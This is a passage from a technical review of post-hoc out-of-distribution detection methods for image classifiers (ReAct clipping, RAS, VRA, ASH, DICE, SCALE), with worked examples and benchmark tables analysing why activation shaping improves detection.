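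Clipping only the highest 1 per cent of ID activations achieves half of the total reduction in FPR95, which supports the idea that a few very large activations cause much of the problem. Lower thresholds also remove more of the information that distinguishes ID images. At $p = 65$, the detector is much worse than without clipping. At $p = 10$, nine in ten ID activations become exactly 0.06, so all ID images have nearly the same feature vector and classification collapses.

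Setting the threshold $c$ too high is safer than setting it too low, because raising $c$ eventually restores the unclipped energy score. *VRA* (2023) later derived an operation that suppresses unusually low activations and amplifies intermediate ones, in addition to capping high ones.

The loss of accuracy at $p = 90$, from 75.08 to 73.75 per cent, is avoidable because the network computes the original feature vector before ReAct clips it. The last layer can process both vectors, so that the original determines the predicted class and the clipped one determines whether the image is accepted. The highest logit may be for a different class in each case, but this does not matter for the energy score, which is not tied to a particular class.

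Sun and colleagues chose $p$ using images of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn from a normal distribution. They tried the seven percentiles in the table and selected 90 because it gave the lowest FPR95 on the noise. They had also checked that noise produces uneven, peaked activations similar to those of the real OOD sets. Unlike ODIN's original tuning, this procedure needs no images from the test sets, and 90 was also the best of the seven percentiles on those sets. This agreement might not hold for another network, but varying $p$ between 85 and 95 changed FPR95 by less than 4 points.

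*Catalyst* (2026) also clips activations at a percentile of ID activations, but it chooses that percentile using ID images with added noise rather than images of pure noise.

The percentile transfers between networks more easily than the threshold, because the scale of the activations can differ. By default, pytorch-ood sets the threshold to $c = 1.0$, which matches the 90th percentile of activations in Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50. Its code does not estimate a percentile from data, so anyone who applies it to another network needs to measure that network's activations first.

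*GEN* also tested a version that computes the percentile from each input's own activations. This needs no training images, but it clips the same share of units in every image, so an image with many large activations gets a higher threshold. On a ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50, this version lowered the energy score's average FPR95 only from 78.01 to 77.70 per cent, while the pooled threshold lowered it to 66.45. On that network, the benefit came from comparing OOD activations with the usual range for ID images. However, neither version improved FPR95 by more than 0.2 points on average across six architectures.

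Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, point out that ReAct applies one global rule regardless of class or architecture. Because the threshold is pooled, if a unit normally has large activations for one familiar class, ReAct clips them just as it would an abnormal peak.

### Combination with different scores

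ReAct can be used with any score computed from the logits. Sun and colleagues combined it with three scores, and clipped at the 90th percentile for the CIFAR networks too. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent with and without clipping, and also AUROC for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 | 81.99 → 87.06 |
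| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 | 85.41 → 90.70 |
| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 | 86.17 → 92.95 |

On ImageNet, clipping lowered FPR95 by 27 points for the energy score, 12 for ODIN and 9 for the softmax score. At least part of this difference arises because the softmax score and ODIN depend only on the gaps between an image's logits, while the energy score also changes when all the logits drop by the same amount.

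In the cloth example, clipping lowers every logit by at least 1.5. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't affect the softmax score, so the score changes only because the dog logit drops by a further 1.5.

| Score | Dog photograph | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| Top logit minus mean logit | 1.80 → 1.67 | 2.47 → 1.47 |
| Energy | 5.4 → 5.1 | 6.7 → 3.8 |

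After clipping, the softmax score still ranks the cloth above the dog, but the top logit minus the mean ranks the dog slightly higher, and the energy score ranks it clearly higher.

Results in *GEN*, which introduced the generalised entropy score, agree with this account. Like the softmax score, generalised entropy does not change when the same amount is added to every logit. On the ResNet-50-D, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 of generalised entropy by 3 points, from 62.08 to 59.08 per cent, and that of the energy score by almost 12 points. Generalised entropy still had the lower FPR95 of the two after clipping.

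A score's sensitivity to the common level of the logits can also make detection worse. On another architecture, RepVGG, clipping raised the energy score's FPR95 from 79.11 to 96.29 per cent but lowered that of generalised entropy from 66.00 to 56.08 per cent. Clipping probably reduced the overall level of the logits more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, while still making the gaps between logits more informative.

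On ImageNet, the energy score's advantage is also smaller in AUROC than in FPR95. Clipping raised AUROC by 6.8 points for the energy score, 5.3 for ODIN and 5.1 for the softmax score. Much of the energy score's extra improvement in FPR95 therefore comes from images near the acceptance threshold.

On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered FPR95 by only 2 to 3 points, whichever score was computed afterwards. Sun and colleagues write that clipping performs best when combined with the energy score, but on CIFAR-10 ODIN without clipping had a lower FPR95 than that combination. The gain may be small partly because the energy score without clipping already had an AUROC of 93.57 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.82 per cent on CIFAR-100.

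Clipping also made detection worse on some test sets, which the averages don't show. With the energy score on CIFAR-10, it raised FPR95 from 10.19 to 16.99 per cent on the cropped LSUN scenes and from 42.77 to 43.97 on Places365, but lowered it on the other four sets. On CIFAR-100, clipping lowered FPR95 on Textures from 85.87 to 59.15 per cent but raised it on the cropped LSUN scenes from 34.78 to 39.99. The cropped LSUN scenes were the easiest set for both networks before clipping. ReAct may clip some activations that helped to separate those images.

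### Why the penultimate layer works best

Sun and colleagues also applied ReAct after each of a ResNet's four blocks of layers. The entries are FPR95 / AUROC in per cent, using the energy score.

| Clipping applied after | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 90.86 / 68.17 | 84.83 / 74.88 |
| Block 2 | 84.12 / 75.32 | 76.25 / 79.37 |
| Block 3 | 73.40 / 80.91 | 63.87 / 86.46 |
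| Block 4 (ReAct) | 59.61 / 87.48 | 31.43 / 92.95 |
| No clipping | 71.93 / 82.82 | 58.41 / 86.17 |

Clipping improved FPR95 only when applied after the last block. The only other gain was a slight improvement in AUROC after the third block on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to early layers detecting simple features, such as edges, that occur in almost any photograph, so ID and OOD images produce similar activations there. Differences related to image content emerge only in deeper layers.

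This explains why early clipping would not help. Early clipping probably also does so much damage because the later layers learned to process unclipped activations. Clipping after the first block changes the input to all of them, even for familiar images, and the distortion can grow from layer to layer. After the last block, only the final linear layer remains, so each logit changes by the weighted sum of the amounts removed from the activations. The paper describes no separate search for the best percentile at each layer, so a milder threshold might have done less damage in the early blocks.

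## Explanations of why clipping separates the two groups

Sun and colleagues explain the benefit of ReAct with a statistical model in which clipping removes more from OOD activations than from ID activations. They also suggest that batch normalisation makes the OOD activations large. Both explanations have gaps, and later work found that raising activations can also help.

### ReAct's model of the activations

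In the model, the ID activation of every penultimate unit follows a rectified Gaussian distribution, which is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ whose negative values are set to zero, as in a ReLU. All units share the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which matches the nearly equal average activations across units on ImageNet images.

For OOD images, each unit has its own typical activation, and individual activations vary around it. A few units have much higher typical activations than the rest, so pooling all units gives a distribution that is wider than the ID one and skewed to the right. Sun and colleagues model it with two half-normal curves that meet at $\mu$. The left half has width $(1+\epsilon)\sigma$ and the right half $(1-\epsilon)\sigma$, so $\epsilon = -0.4$ gives widths of $0.6\sigma$ and $1.4\sigma$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the curve is a normal distribution.

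If clipping replaces an activation $z$ by $\min(z, c)$, the average reduction is

$$\mathbb{E}[z - \min(z,c)] = (1-\epsilon)^2\,\sigma\,\phi(u) - (1-\epsilon)(c-\mu)\,[1-\Phi(u)], \qquad u = \frac{c-\mu}{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. Take $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the values in the paper's own illustration. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no skew, $u$ is 1, $\phi(1)$ is 0.242 and $1-\Phi(1)$ is 0.159. The reduction is 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.042. The table adds three wider or more skewed cases and the average activation before and after clipping.

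| $\sigma$ | $\epsilon$ | Average before | Reduction | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.823 | 0.137 | 0.686 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.179 | 0.481 | 0.698 |

If the first row describes ID activations and the last row OOD activations, clipping removes more than eleven times as much from the OOD activations. Their larger spread and their skew both contribute to this difference.

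The last column shows that, with these parameters, the average OOD activation is 0.64 higher than the average ID activation before clipping and still 0.20 higher after it. On the real ResNet-50, however, the energy score had an AUROC of 86 per cent even without clipping, so ID images usually scored higher than OOD images. The model leaves out whatever raises the ID scores. A likely candidate is the match between activations and weights. A photograph of a dog activates units with large positive weights for "dog", whereas the model treats all units as interchangeable.

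### From activations to logits

Sun and colleagues extend the result to the logits by assuming that the weights of each class add up to a positive number, because lowering an activation that has a negative weight raises the logit. If clipping reduces the average activation by $\delta$ more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, it reduces the expected logit of class $k$ by $\delta \sum_i W_{ik}$ more for OOD inputs. For a class whose weights add up to 5, the reductions in the table's first and last rows lower the logit by 0.2 for ID images and by 2.4 for OOD images. If the weights added up to −5, clipping would raise the logit by the same amounts, so the increase would be larger for OOD images.

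The paper presents this assumption as harmless, because adding a constant $a$ to every weight can make all the sums positive. Each logit then rises by $a$ times the sum of the activations. That amount is the same for every class, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The energy score does not:

$$\log \sum_k e^{f_k + a\sum_i \bar{h}_i} = \log \sum_k e^{f_k} + a \sum_i \bar{h}_i$$

The new score is the old one plus a multiple of the image's total clipped activation. If $a$ is large, the new score ranks images almost entirely by that total. The assumption is therefore harmless for the softmax score but not for the energy score, which ReAct uses by default.

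Sun and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they do not impose it in their main experiments. They also report that adding the constant before applying ReAct helps detection, and take this as support for the theory. It may instead mean that the total clipped activation is itself a useful score. In the skewed example above, the extra term would favour OOD images, whose clipped activations average 0.698, compared with 0.500 for ID images. If the term helps on a real network, the total clipped activation there is probably higher for ID images, contrary to the example.

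A larger overall drop in the logits does not by itself change the softmax score, so the argument does not explain why clipping improved detection with that score on ImageNet. Clipping must also change the gaps between logits, which depend on the weights of individual units and not only on their sums.

The argument also compares only averages, while detection depends on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and OOD scores with mean 7 and standard deviation 1. The threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID images is 6.7, and 61 per cent of OOD images score above it (the FPR95). If the ID standard deviation falls to 1 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 8.4 and FPR95 falls to 9 per cent.

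### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises the input of each unit. After training, it uses a mean $m_{\text{in}}$ and a standard deviation $s_{\text{in}}$ that the network recorded on the training images, followed by a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - m_{\text{in}}}{s_{\text{in}}} + \beta$$

Suppose a unit's input has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on training images, but mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on plant photographs. Batch normalization uses the training statistics for both groups. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, its output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on training images, but mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on the plant photographs. Sun and colleagues argue that this mismatch between the training statistics and the new inputs causes the abnormally high activations.

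One test of the idea was to recompute the statistics on a batch of OOD images. In the example, the plants' output would then also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the ResNet-50, the unit averages for iNaturalist became nearly flat, like those for ImageNet, and the energy score separated the two groups much better. The table entries are AUROC in per cent.

| OOD set | No clipping | ReAct | Recomputed statistics |
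|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

The original table for this experiment swaps the labels SUN and Places, as does the reprint in Sun's thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*. The labels here follow the paper's main results, which match the table's values both without clipping and with ReAct. This correction assumes that the mistake affected the whole column, including the recomputed statistics.

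The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The method itself partly produces the flat averages, because the recomputed statistics give every normalised unit the same mean and spread before the learned scale and shift. The procedure also requires knowing which images are OOD, because the network uses different statistics for ID and OOD images. The detector therefore compares scores from two differently adjusted networks. A useful control would recompute the statistics on ImageNet photographs from only a few classes. If those photographs also became easy to separate from the rest of ImageNet, the change of statistics, rather than the unfamiliarity of the images, would explain much of the result.

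Sun and colleagues call the result an upper bound on ReAct's performance but do not prove that it is one. Another way of reshaping the same network's activations, described below, reached an AUROC of 95.62 per cent on Textures, compared with 91.43 per cent in the table.

Networks without batch normalisation offer a more direct test. Group normalisation computes its statistics from the image being processed, and weight normalisation rescales the weights instead of the activations. Neither applies stored training statistics to a new image, so this kind of mismatch cannot arise. Sun and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with each and found that clipping still helped:

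| Normalisation | FPR95, average (%) | AUROC, average (%) | FPR95, Textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41 → 31.43 | 86.17 → 92.95 | 53.72 → 47.30 |
| Group | 66.28 → 51.58 | 85.38 → 87.48 | 69.17 → 62.50 |
| Weight | 50.34 → 26.80 | 87.62 → 93.76 | 61.65 → 13.74 |

With weight normalisation, clipping reduced FPR95 by almost as much as with batch normalisation, and the activations on iNaturalist were just as irregular. Batch normalisation is therefore not necessary for the effect. The gain with group normalisation was smaller and less consistent, and AUROC on Textures fell from 83.22 to 81.76 per cent.

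Batch normalisation is not sufficient for clipping to help either. *VRA* reports results for two versions of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Clipping raised average FPR95 from 54.33 to 67.81 per cent without batch normalisation and from 50.49 to 59.02 per cent with it. Whether clipping helps must therefore depend on something else in the architecture. Sun and colleagues offer a broader explanation for all three normalisation methods, which is that training adapts a network to ID images only and leaves its activations on other images uncontrolled. This is plausible, but it does not predict which networks will benefit.

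### Replacing the values and keeping their order

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tests whether the benefit of clipping comes from lowering large activations. Its method, RAS, first builds a reference profile from ID images. It sorts each image's penultimate-layer activations from largest to smallest, then averages the sorted lists position by position, so the first entry in the profile is the average largest activation.

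For a new image, RAS replaces each activation with the profile entry of the same rank, so the largest activation becomes the first entry, the second largest becomes the second, and so on. The last layer then computes the logits, and RAS uses their energy score to detect OOD images. RAS has no threshold to tune, and a small number of ID images is enough to build a useful profile.

After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, so the sum, the maximum and the length of the feature vector are also the same. Only the assignment of values to units varies. In the earlier ReAct example, the dog photograph had the activations (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and the woven cloth had (2.5, 0.8, 0). Both rank the units in the same order, so RAS would turn them into the same vector and could not separate them, while clipping could. A real network with 512 or 2,048 units has far more possible orders.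 On ImageNet, replacing the activations changed the ResNet-50's classification accuracy only from 76.17 to 76.04 per cent, so the order alone preserves nearly all the information needed to choose a class.

Guglielmo and Masana then split the method in two. One version only lowers activations that exceed their entry in the profile. This is close to ReAct, except that the cap depends on the activation's rank, while ReAct uses the same cap for every activation. The other only raises activations that fall below their entry. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the energy scores and the change in average AUROC. The OOD energy values are averaged over all OpenOOD test sets.

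| ID set | Shift | ID scores | OOD scores | Gap between means | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 9.09 ± 1.51 | 5.96 ± 1.69 | 3.13 | |
| | Up only | 9.32 ± 1.24 | 6.74 ± 1.47 | 2.58 | +0.13 |
| | Down only | 8.47 ± 1.05 | 5.87 ± 1.42 | 2.60 | +1.53 |
| | Both | 8.67 ± 0.84 | 6.66 ± 1.27 | 2.01 | +0.20 |
| ImageNet-1K | None | 17.16 ± 4.38 | 12.31 ± 2.48 | 4.85 | |
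| | Up only | 17.94 ± 4.03 | 13.00 ± 2.20 | 4.94 | +2.17 |
| | Down only | 16.16 ± 3.29 | 11.85 ± 1.96 | 4.31 | +2.01 |
| | Both | 16.94 ± 3.12 | 12.55 ± 1.87 | 4.39 | +2.86 |

Raising activations improved average AUROC on both datasets, which an account based only on excessive activations does not predict. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 gave similar results, with gains of 1.53 and 2.45 points for the full method. Lowering activations was more reliable, improving AUROC on all 22 combinations of ID and OOD sets, while raising them improved it on 17. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN's house-number images as OOD, raising activations reduced AUROC by 1.52 points and the full method reduced it by 2.97. This is why lowering alone worked better than the full method on CIFAR-10.

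The scores are also inconsistent with the claim that detection improves because the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores widens. On ImageNet, lowering activations reduced the mean ID score by 0.99 and the mean OOD score by 0.47, so the gap shrank while detection improved. Across four ID sets and three versions of the method, the gap shrank in 11 of 12 cases, but average AUROC rose in all 12. These results show that a method of this kind can improve detection without widening the gap, but not that ReAct also narrows it, because these operations are not identical to ReAct's clipping.

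Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvement mainly to a smaller spread of scores in both groups. This explanation is incomplete, because an increasing function applied to all scores can compress them without changing their order, which determines AUROC. If the ImageNet scores were normally distributed, the means and spreads in the table would imply a rise in AUROC from about 83 to 89 per cent with the full method, but the measured rise was 2.86 points. Much of the compression therefore probably affects images that the score already ranked correctly, such as ID images with very high scores.

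The sorted profiles also test ReAct's premise about large activations, because sorting each image's activations before averaging preserves peaks that unit averages can hide. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the largest activations were higher for OOD images than for ID images, as ReAct assumes, and the small ones were lower. Both differences were reversed on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

The premise of ReAct's model therefore holds for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10, which fits the much smaller gains from clipping on CIFAR-10. It also explains why shifting activations upward did harm on CIFAR-10, where OOD images had weaker top activations. Raising these to the ID level increased the mean OOD score by 0.77, while the mean ID score rose by only 0.23. But lowering activations still helped on CIFAR-10, even though the OOD images had smaller peaks on average. This may be because averages hide the images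 that matter most. An OOD image that scores higher than many ID images may owe its score to a few large activations, and drops below those images when the activations shrink. An ID image with a very high score can lose more and still rank above the OOD images.

The shape of the profile can matter as well as the length of the feature vector. Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with rescaling all vectors to the same length, using a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the detector's average FPR was 79.5 per cent on the original vectors, 72.9 after rescaling, and 50.0 after RAS. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the values were 49.5, 52.0 and 48.9, so neither change made much difference.

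### Deriving the best curve

Instead of choosing a curve for the activations by inspection, as ReAct does, one can state what it should achieve and calculate the best one. *VRA*, short for variational rectified activation, looks for a function $g$ that widens the gap between the average ID and OOD activations while changing ID activations as little as possible:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

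The number $\lambda$ sets how much a wider gap is worth. Let $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(z)$ be the densities of the activation value $z$ in the two groups. Each value of $z$ contributes separately to the total, so one can set the derivative with respect to $g(z)$ to zero for each value:

$$2\,(g(z)-z)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) - 2\lambda\,(p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)) = 0$$

which gives

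$$g^*(z) - z = \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

The best curve raises values that are more common in ID images and lowers values that are more common in OOD images. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a value twice as common in ID images as in OOD images rises by 0.25, and one three times as common in OOD images falls by 1.

Exact clipping cannot be this optimum unless it leaves every activation unchanged. It leaves values below $c$ unchanged, which is optimal only if the ID and OOD densities are equal there, and lowers values above $c$, which is optimal only if the OOD density is higher there. The OOD density would then integrate to more than 1, which is impossible. Clipping followed by a fixed upward shift of all activations can be optimal, but only if the ratio of OOD to ID density is constant below $c$ and increases linearly above it.

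Using histograms of ImageNet and several OOD sets, *VRA* finds that the optimal curve lowers unusually small and large activations and raises those in between. The OOD density is unknown in practice, so the method uses a simpler curve that sets activations below a threshold $\alpha$ to zero, leaves those between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged and caps the rest at $\beta$. ReAct's clipping is the special case of this simpler curve with $\alpha = 0$, but it is not a special case of the optimal one. A second version, VRA+, also adds a constant to the intermediate values.

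On the ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 31.43 per cent for ReAct, 25.49 for VRA and 23.31 for VRA+. Almost all of VRA's advantage came from Textures, where its FPR95 was 21.47 per cent, compared with 47.30 for ReAct. On SUN and Places, VRA was 3 to 4 points worse than ReAct. Removing small activations seems to help with only some kinds of unfamiliar image, as one would expect if the best curve depends on the OOD density.

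The paper also tested the optimal curve, using densities estimated from the OOD test sets. With all the data, FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.50 per cent, but that curve was fitted to the same images it was tested on. With a random 1 per cent of the images, FPR95 was 13.09 per cent, about half of VRA's. The second result is better evidence that a well-chosen curve could achieve more, but choosing one this way requires examples of the OOD images to expect.

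VRA's objective has the same weakness as ReAct's theory, because it separates average activations but does not account for the spread of the scores or the weights of the last layer. A further version, VRA++, adds a multiple of the sum of the reshaped activations to the energy score, so the score directly includes the quantity whose average the objective separates. VRA++ lowered average FPR95 on the ResNet-50 to 18.63 per cent. Adding a constant to all the weights in ReAct adds a term of the same form to its energy score, which may be why that change also helped.

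Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare VRA with the method in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024). By their account, both methods separate the average features of the two groups, but VRA limits the average squared change, while Zhao and colleagues limit the change at each point. Zhao and colleagues then simplify the problem so that the solution no longer needs the OOD distribution. The resulting curve is negative for small activations, rises in the middle and falls again for large ones. Both ReAct and this curve reduce the influence of very large activations, but ReAct keeps them at its maximum output, while the curve lowers them below its maximum.

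The framework of Mondal and colleagues, first published in 2025, separates whole distributions instead of averages. It allows the reshaped activation $\tilde{Z}$ to be partly random given the original activation $Z$, and minimises

$$L = -D_{\text{KL}} + \alpha\,\big[I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{Z};Y)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ID and OOD distributions of $\tilde{Z}$, summed over both directions, and $Y$ indicates whether the image is ID or OOD. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bracket therefore favours a $\tilde{Z}$ that keeps little of the original activation except what helps to tell ID from OOD. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, unrelated to VRA's thresholds.

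There is no formula for the solution, so Mondal and colleagues compute it numerically for one unit at a time. They assume that ID activations are normally distributed and try three OOD distributions:

- With a normal distribution that has the same spread but a higher mean, the average curve rises for small values and falls for large ones.
- With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it is zero for small values, then jumps and rises, much like VRA's curve.
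- With a distribution concentrated away from the ID mean, it has a similar shape to the Laplace case.

In all three cases, a larger $\alpha$ flattens the curve for large values, so clipping approximates the result of strong compression but is not an exact special case of it. The optimal solution also kept some randomness in every simulation, while ReAct has none. Mondal and colleagues found stronger compression more useful on noisier OOD sets, which suggests that clipping is a cautious choice when large activations are unreliable.

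They also suggest that ReAct implicitly assumes normally distributed OOD activations and strong compression. The simulations do not establish this, because the other two distributions also produced a curve with a flat top like ReAct's. However, in the first case the best curve can flatten at the top even though the OOD activations have neither a larger spread nor any skew, the two properties on which ReAct's own theory relies.

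In practice, Mondal and colleagues replace the computed curves with a function made of three straight segments, with seven adjustable parameters. Some settings reduce it to plain clipping, while others suppress small activations or make the function slope downwards for large ones. They search for the parameters that give the highest AUROC on a validation set of ID and OOD images, so the method needs example OOD images for tuning. Any advantage over ReAct could come from the extra parameters as well as from the theory that suggested the function's shape.

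## Pruning and rescaling activations

ReAct lowers an image's largest activations and leaves the rest unchanged. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which sets most of the smaller activations to zero and keeps or enlarges the others. Both methods improved detection on the same ResNet-50, even though they change the activations in nearly opposite ways.

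### The three forms of ASH

ASH sorts an image's own penultimate activations, finds their $p$-th percentile and sets everything below it to zero. At $p = 90$, about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units survive. The three forms differ in what happens to these survivors:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the number of survivors.
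- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ compares the sums before and after pruning.

Write $Q$ for the sum of all the activations and $Q_p$ for the sum of those above the percentile. Then

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

If no activation is negative, $r$ is at least 1, and it grows as the surviving activations make up a smaller share of the total. As with ReAct, the detector usually computes the energy score from the resulting logits.

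The entries of the feature vectors (5, 3, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) add up to 10 in each case. Keeping only the top two entries leaves a sum of 8 in the first, peaked vector and 5.5 in the second, flatter one, so $r$ is 1.25 and 1.82 respectively, and $e^r$ is about 3.5 and 6.2.

| Operation | Peaked vector | Flat vector | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3, 1, 1, 0) | (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) | 10 and 10 |
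| ASH-P | (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 2.5, 0, 0, 0) | 8 and 5.5 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | 10 and 10 |
| ASH-S | (17.5, 10.5, 0, 0, 0) | (18.5, 15.4, 0, 0, 0) | 27.9 and 33.9 |

Pruning removes more activation from the flat vector, but the scaling factor in ASH-S more than offsets the loss. ASH-B produces the same vector for both images because their activations have the same total and the same two strongest units.

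ReAct takes its threshold from ID data, whereas ASH computes a new one for each image and needs no training statistics. ASH still requires choosing $p$, and the best values in the original experiments ranged from 65 to 95. Djurisic and colleagues also tried a single threshold computed from the training data, and it was worse at every pruning level they compared. In the experiments in *GEN*, however, ReAct worked better with a threshold from the training data than with one computed for each image. The difference makes sense because ReAct compares activations with their normal range, while ASH picks out the strongest units within one image.

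### ASH's original results

In 2022, ASH-B and ASH-S had the best averages on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-101. The table gives FPR95 / AUROC as percentages, averaged over the usual four OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR.

| Method | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 / 86.17 | 62.39 / 84.91 | 26.55 / 94.57 | 68.45 / 81.19 |
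| ReAct | 31.43 / 92.95 | 45.02 / 89.47 | 26.45 / 94.95 | 62.27 / 84.47 |
| DICE | 34.75 / 90.77 | 41.92 / 89.60 | 20.83 / 95.24 | 49.72 / 87.23 |
| ASH-P | 50.32 / 89.04 | 57.15 / 87.34 | 23.45 / 95.22 | 64.53 / 82.71 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 / 95.06 | 35.66 / 92.13 | 20.23 / 96.02 | 48.73 / 88.04 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 / 95.12 | 38.67 / 90.95 | 15.05 / 96.61 | 41.40 / 90.02 |

On ResNet-50, ASH-S's lead over ReAct comes entirely from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.30 to 11.93 per cent, and iNaturalist, where it fell from 20.38 to 11.49. On the other two sets, SUN and Places, ASH-S was 4 and 6 points worse. The paper overstates its CIFAR results when it says that all forms of ASH clearly beat the existing methods, because ASH-P had a higher FPR95 than DICE on both CIFAR datasets and a higher one than ReAct on CIFAR-100.

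DICE, which Sun and Li proposed in 2022, prunes weights instead of activations. It multiplies each weight in the last layer by the average ID activation of its unit, keeps the weights with the largest products and sets the others to zero. A weight of 0.5 on a unit that averages 1 outranks a weight of 2 on a unit that averages 0.1. DICE removes the same weights for every image, whereas ASH removes different units each time. DICE combined well with ReAct, reaching an average FPR95 of 27.25 per cent on ResNet-50 and 31.64 per cent on MobileNet-v2, where the combination beat every form of ASH. It did less well on the OpenOOD test sets, where Guglielmo and Masana measured a lower AUROC for DICE than for the plain energy score on all four standard setups, by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on the others.

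Djurisic and colleagues then tested an extreme version of ASH that replaces each surviving activation with a random number between 0 and 10. With 65 per cent of the activations pruned, the ResNet-50's average FPR95 was 45.37 per cent and its AUROC 90.80, both better than the energy score's. The random numbers contain no information about the image, so the detector must have relied on which units survived. RAS, which keeps only the order of the activations, uses similar information. With 90 per cent pruned, the random version's FPR95 was 59.35 per cent, no better than the energy score's, although its AUROC was still higher.

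Pruning reduces accuracy only slightly. If the ResNet-50 also used the pruned activations to assign labels, its accuracy would fall from 76.13 per cent to 76.01 per cent with 65 per cent of the activations removed, and to 74.98 per cent with 90 per cent removed. ASH-B is an exception, because without pruning it gives every unit the same value, which makes the classifier useless.

Like clipping, ASH works best on the penultimate activations. Pruning 90 per cent of the activations in the first block lowered accuracy to 28.57 per cent and AUROC to 59.46. In the third block, pruning alone left accuracy at 75 per cent, but adding the rescaling factor reduced it to 5 per cent. Later layers probably do not work properly on inputs several times their usual size, whereas the last linear layer just returns larger logits.

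### SCALE removes the pruning

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that the whole benefit of ASH-S comes from the factor. Their method, SCALE, computes $r$ as before but removes nothing:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = e^{r} h(x)$$

The percentile now determines only which activations enter $Q_p$. In the example, SCALE turns the peaked vector into (17.5, 10.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0) and the flat one into (18.5, 15.4, 12.3, 9.2, 6.2). Their sums, which were equal, are now 34.9 and 61.6. SCALE amplifies flat vectors more, so it helps detection if familiar images have flatter vectors than unfamiliar ones.

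Pruning changes the sum from $Q$ to $Q/r$, ASH-S changes it to $Q e^r/r$, and SCALE changes it to $Q e^r$. If two images have the same original sum, the more peaked one therefore has the larger sum after pruning, and the flatter one has the larger sum after SCALE. The flatter one also has the larger sum after ASH-S, but the difference is smaller because $e^r/r$ grows more slowly than $e^r$. This agrees with a plot by Xu and colleagues in which the AUROC of ASH lies between those of pruning alone and scaling alone.

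Because the last layer is linear, SCALE multiplies every logit by $e^r$, apart from the layer's added constants. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature $e^{-r}$ for each image, about 0.29 and 0.16 in the example. If the top logit is positive and the enlarged gaps to its rivals are wide, the energy score is close to

$$e^{r} \max_i f_i(x)$$

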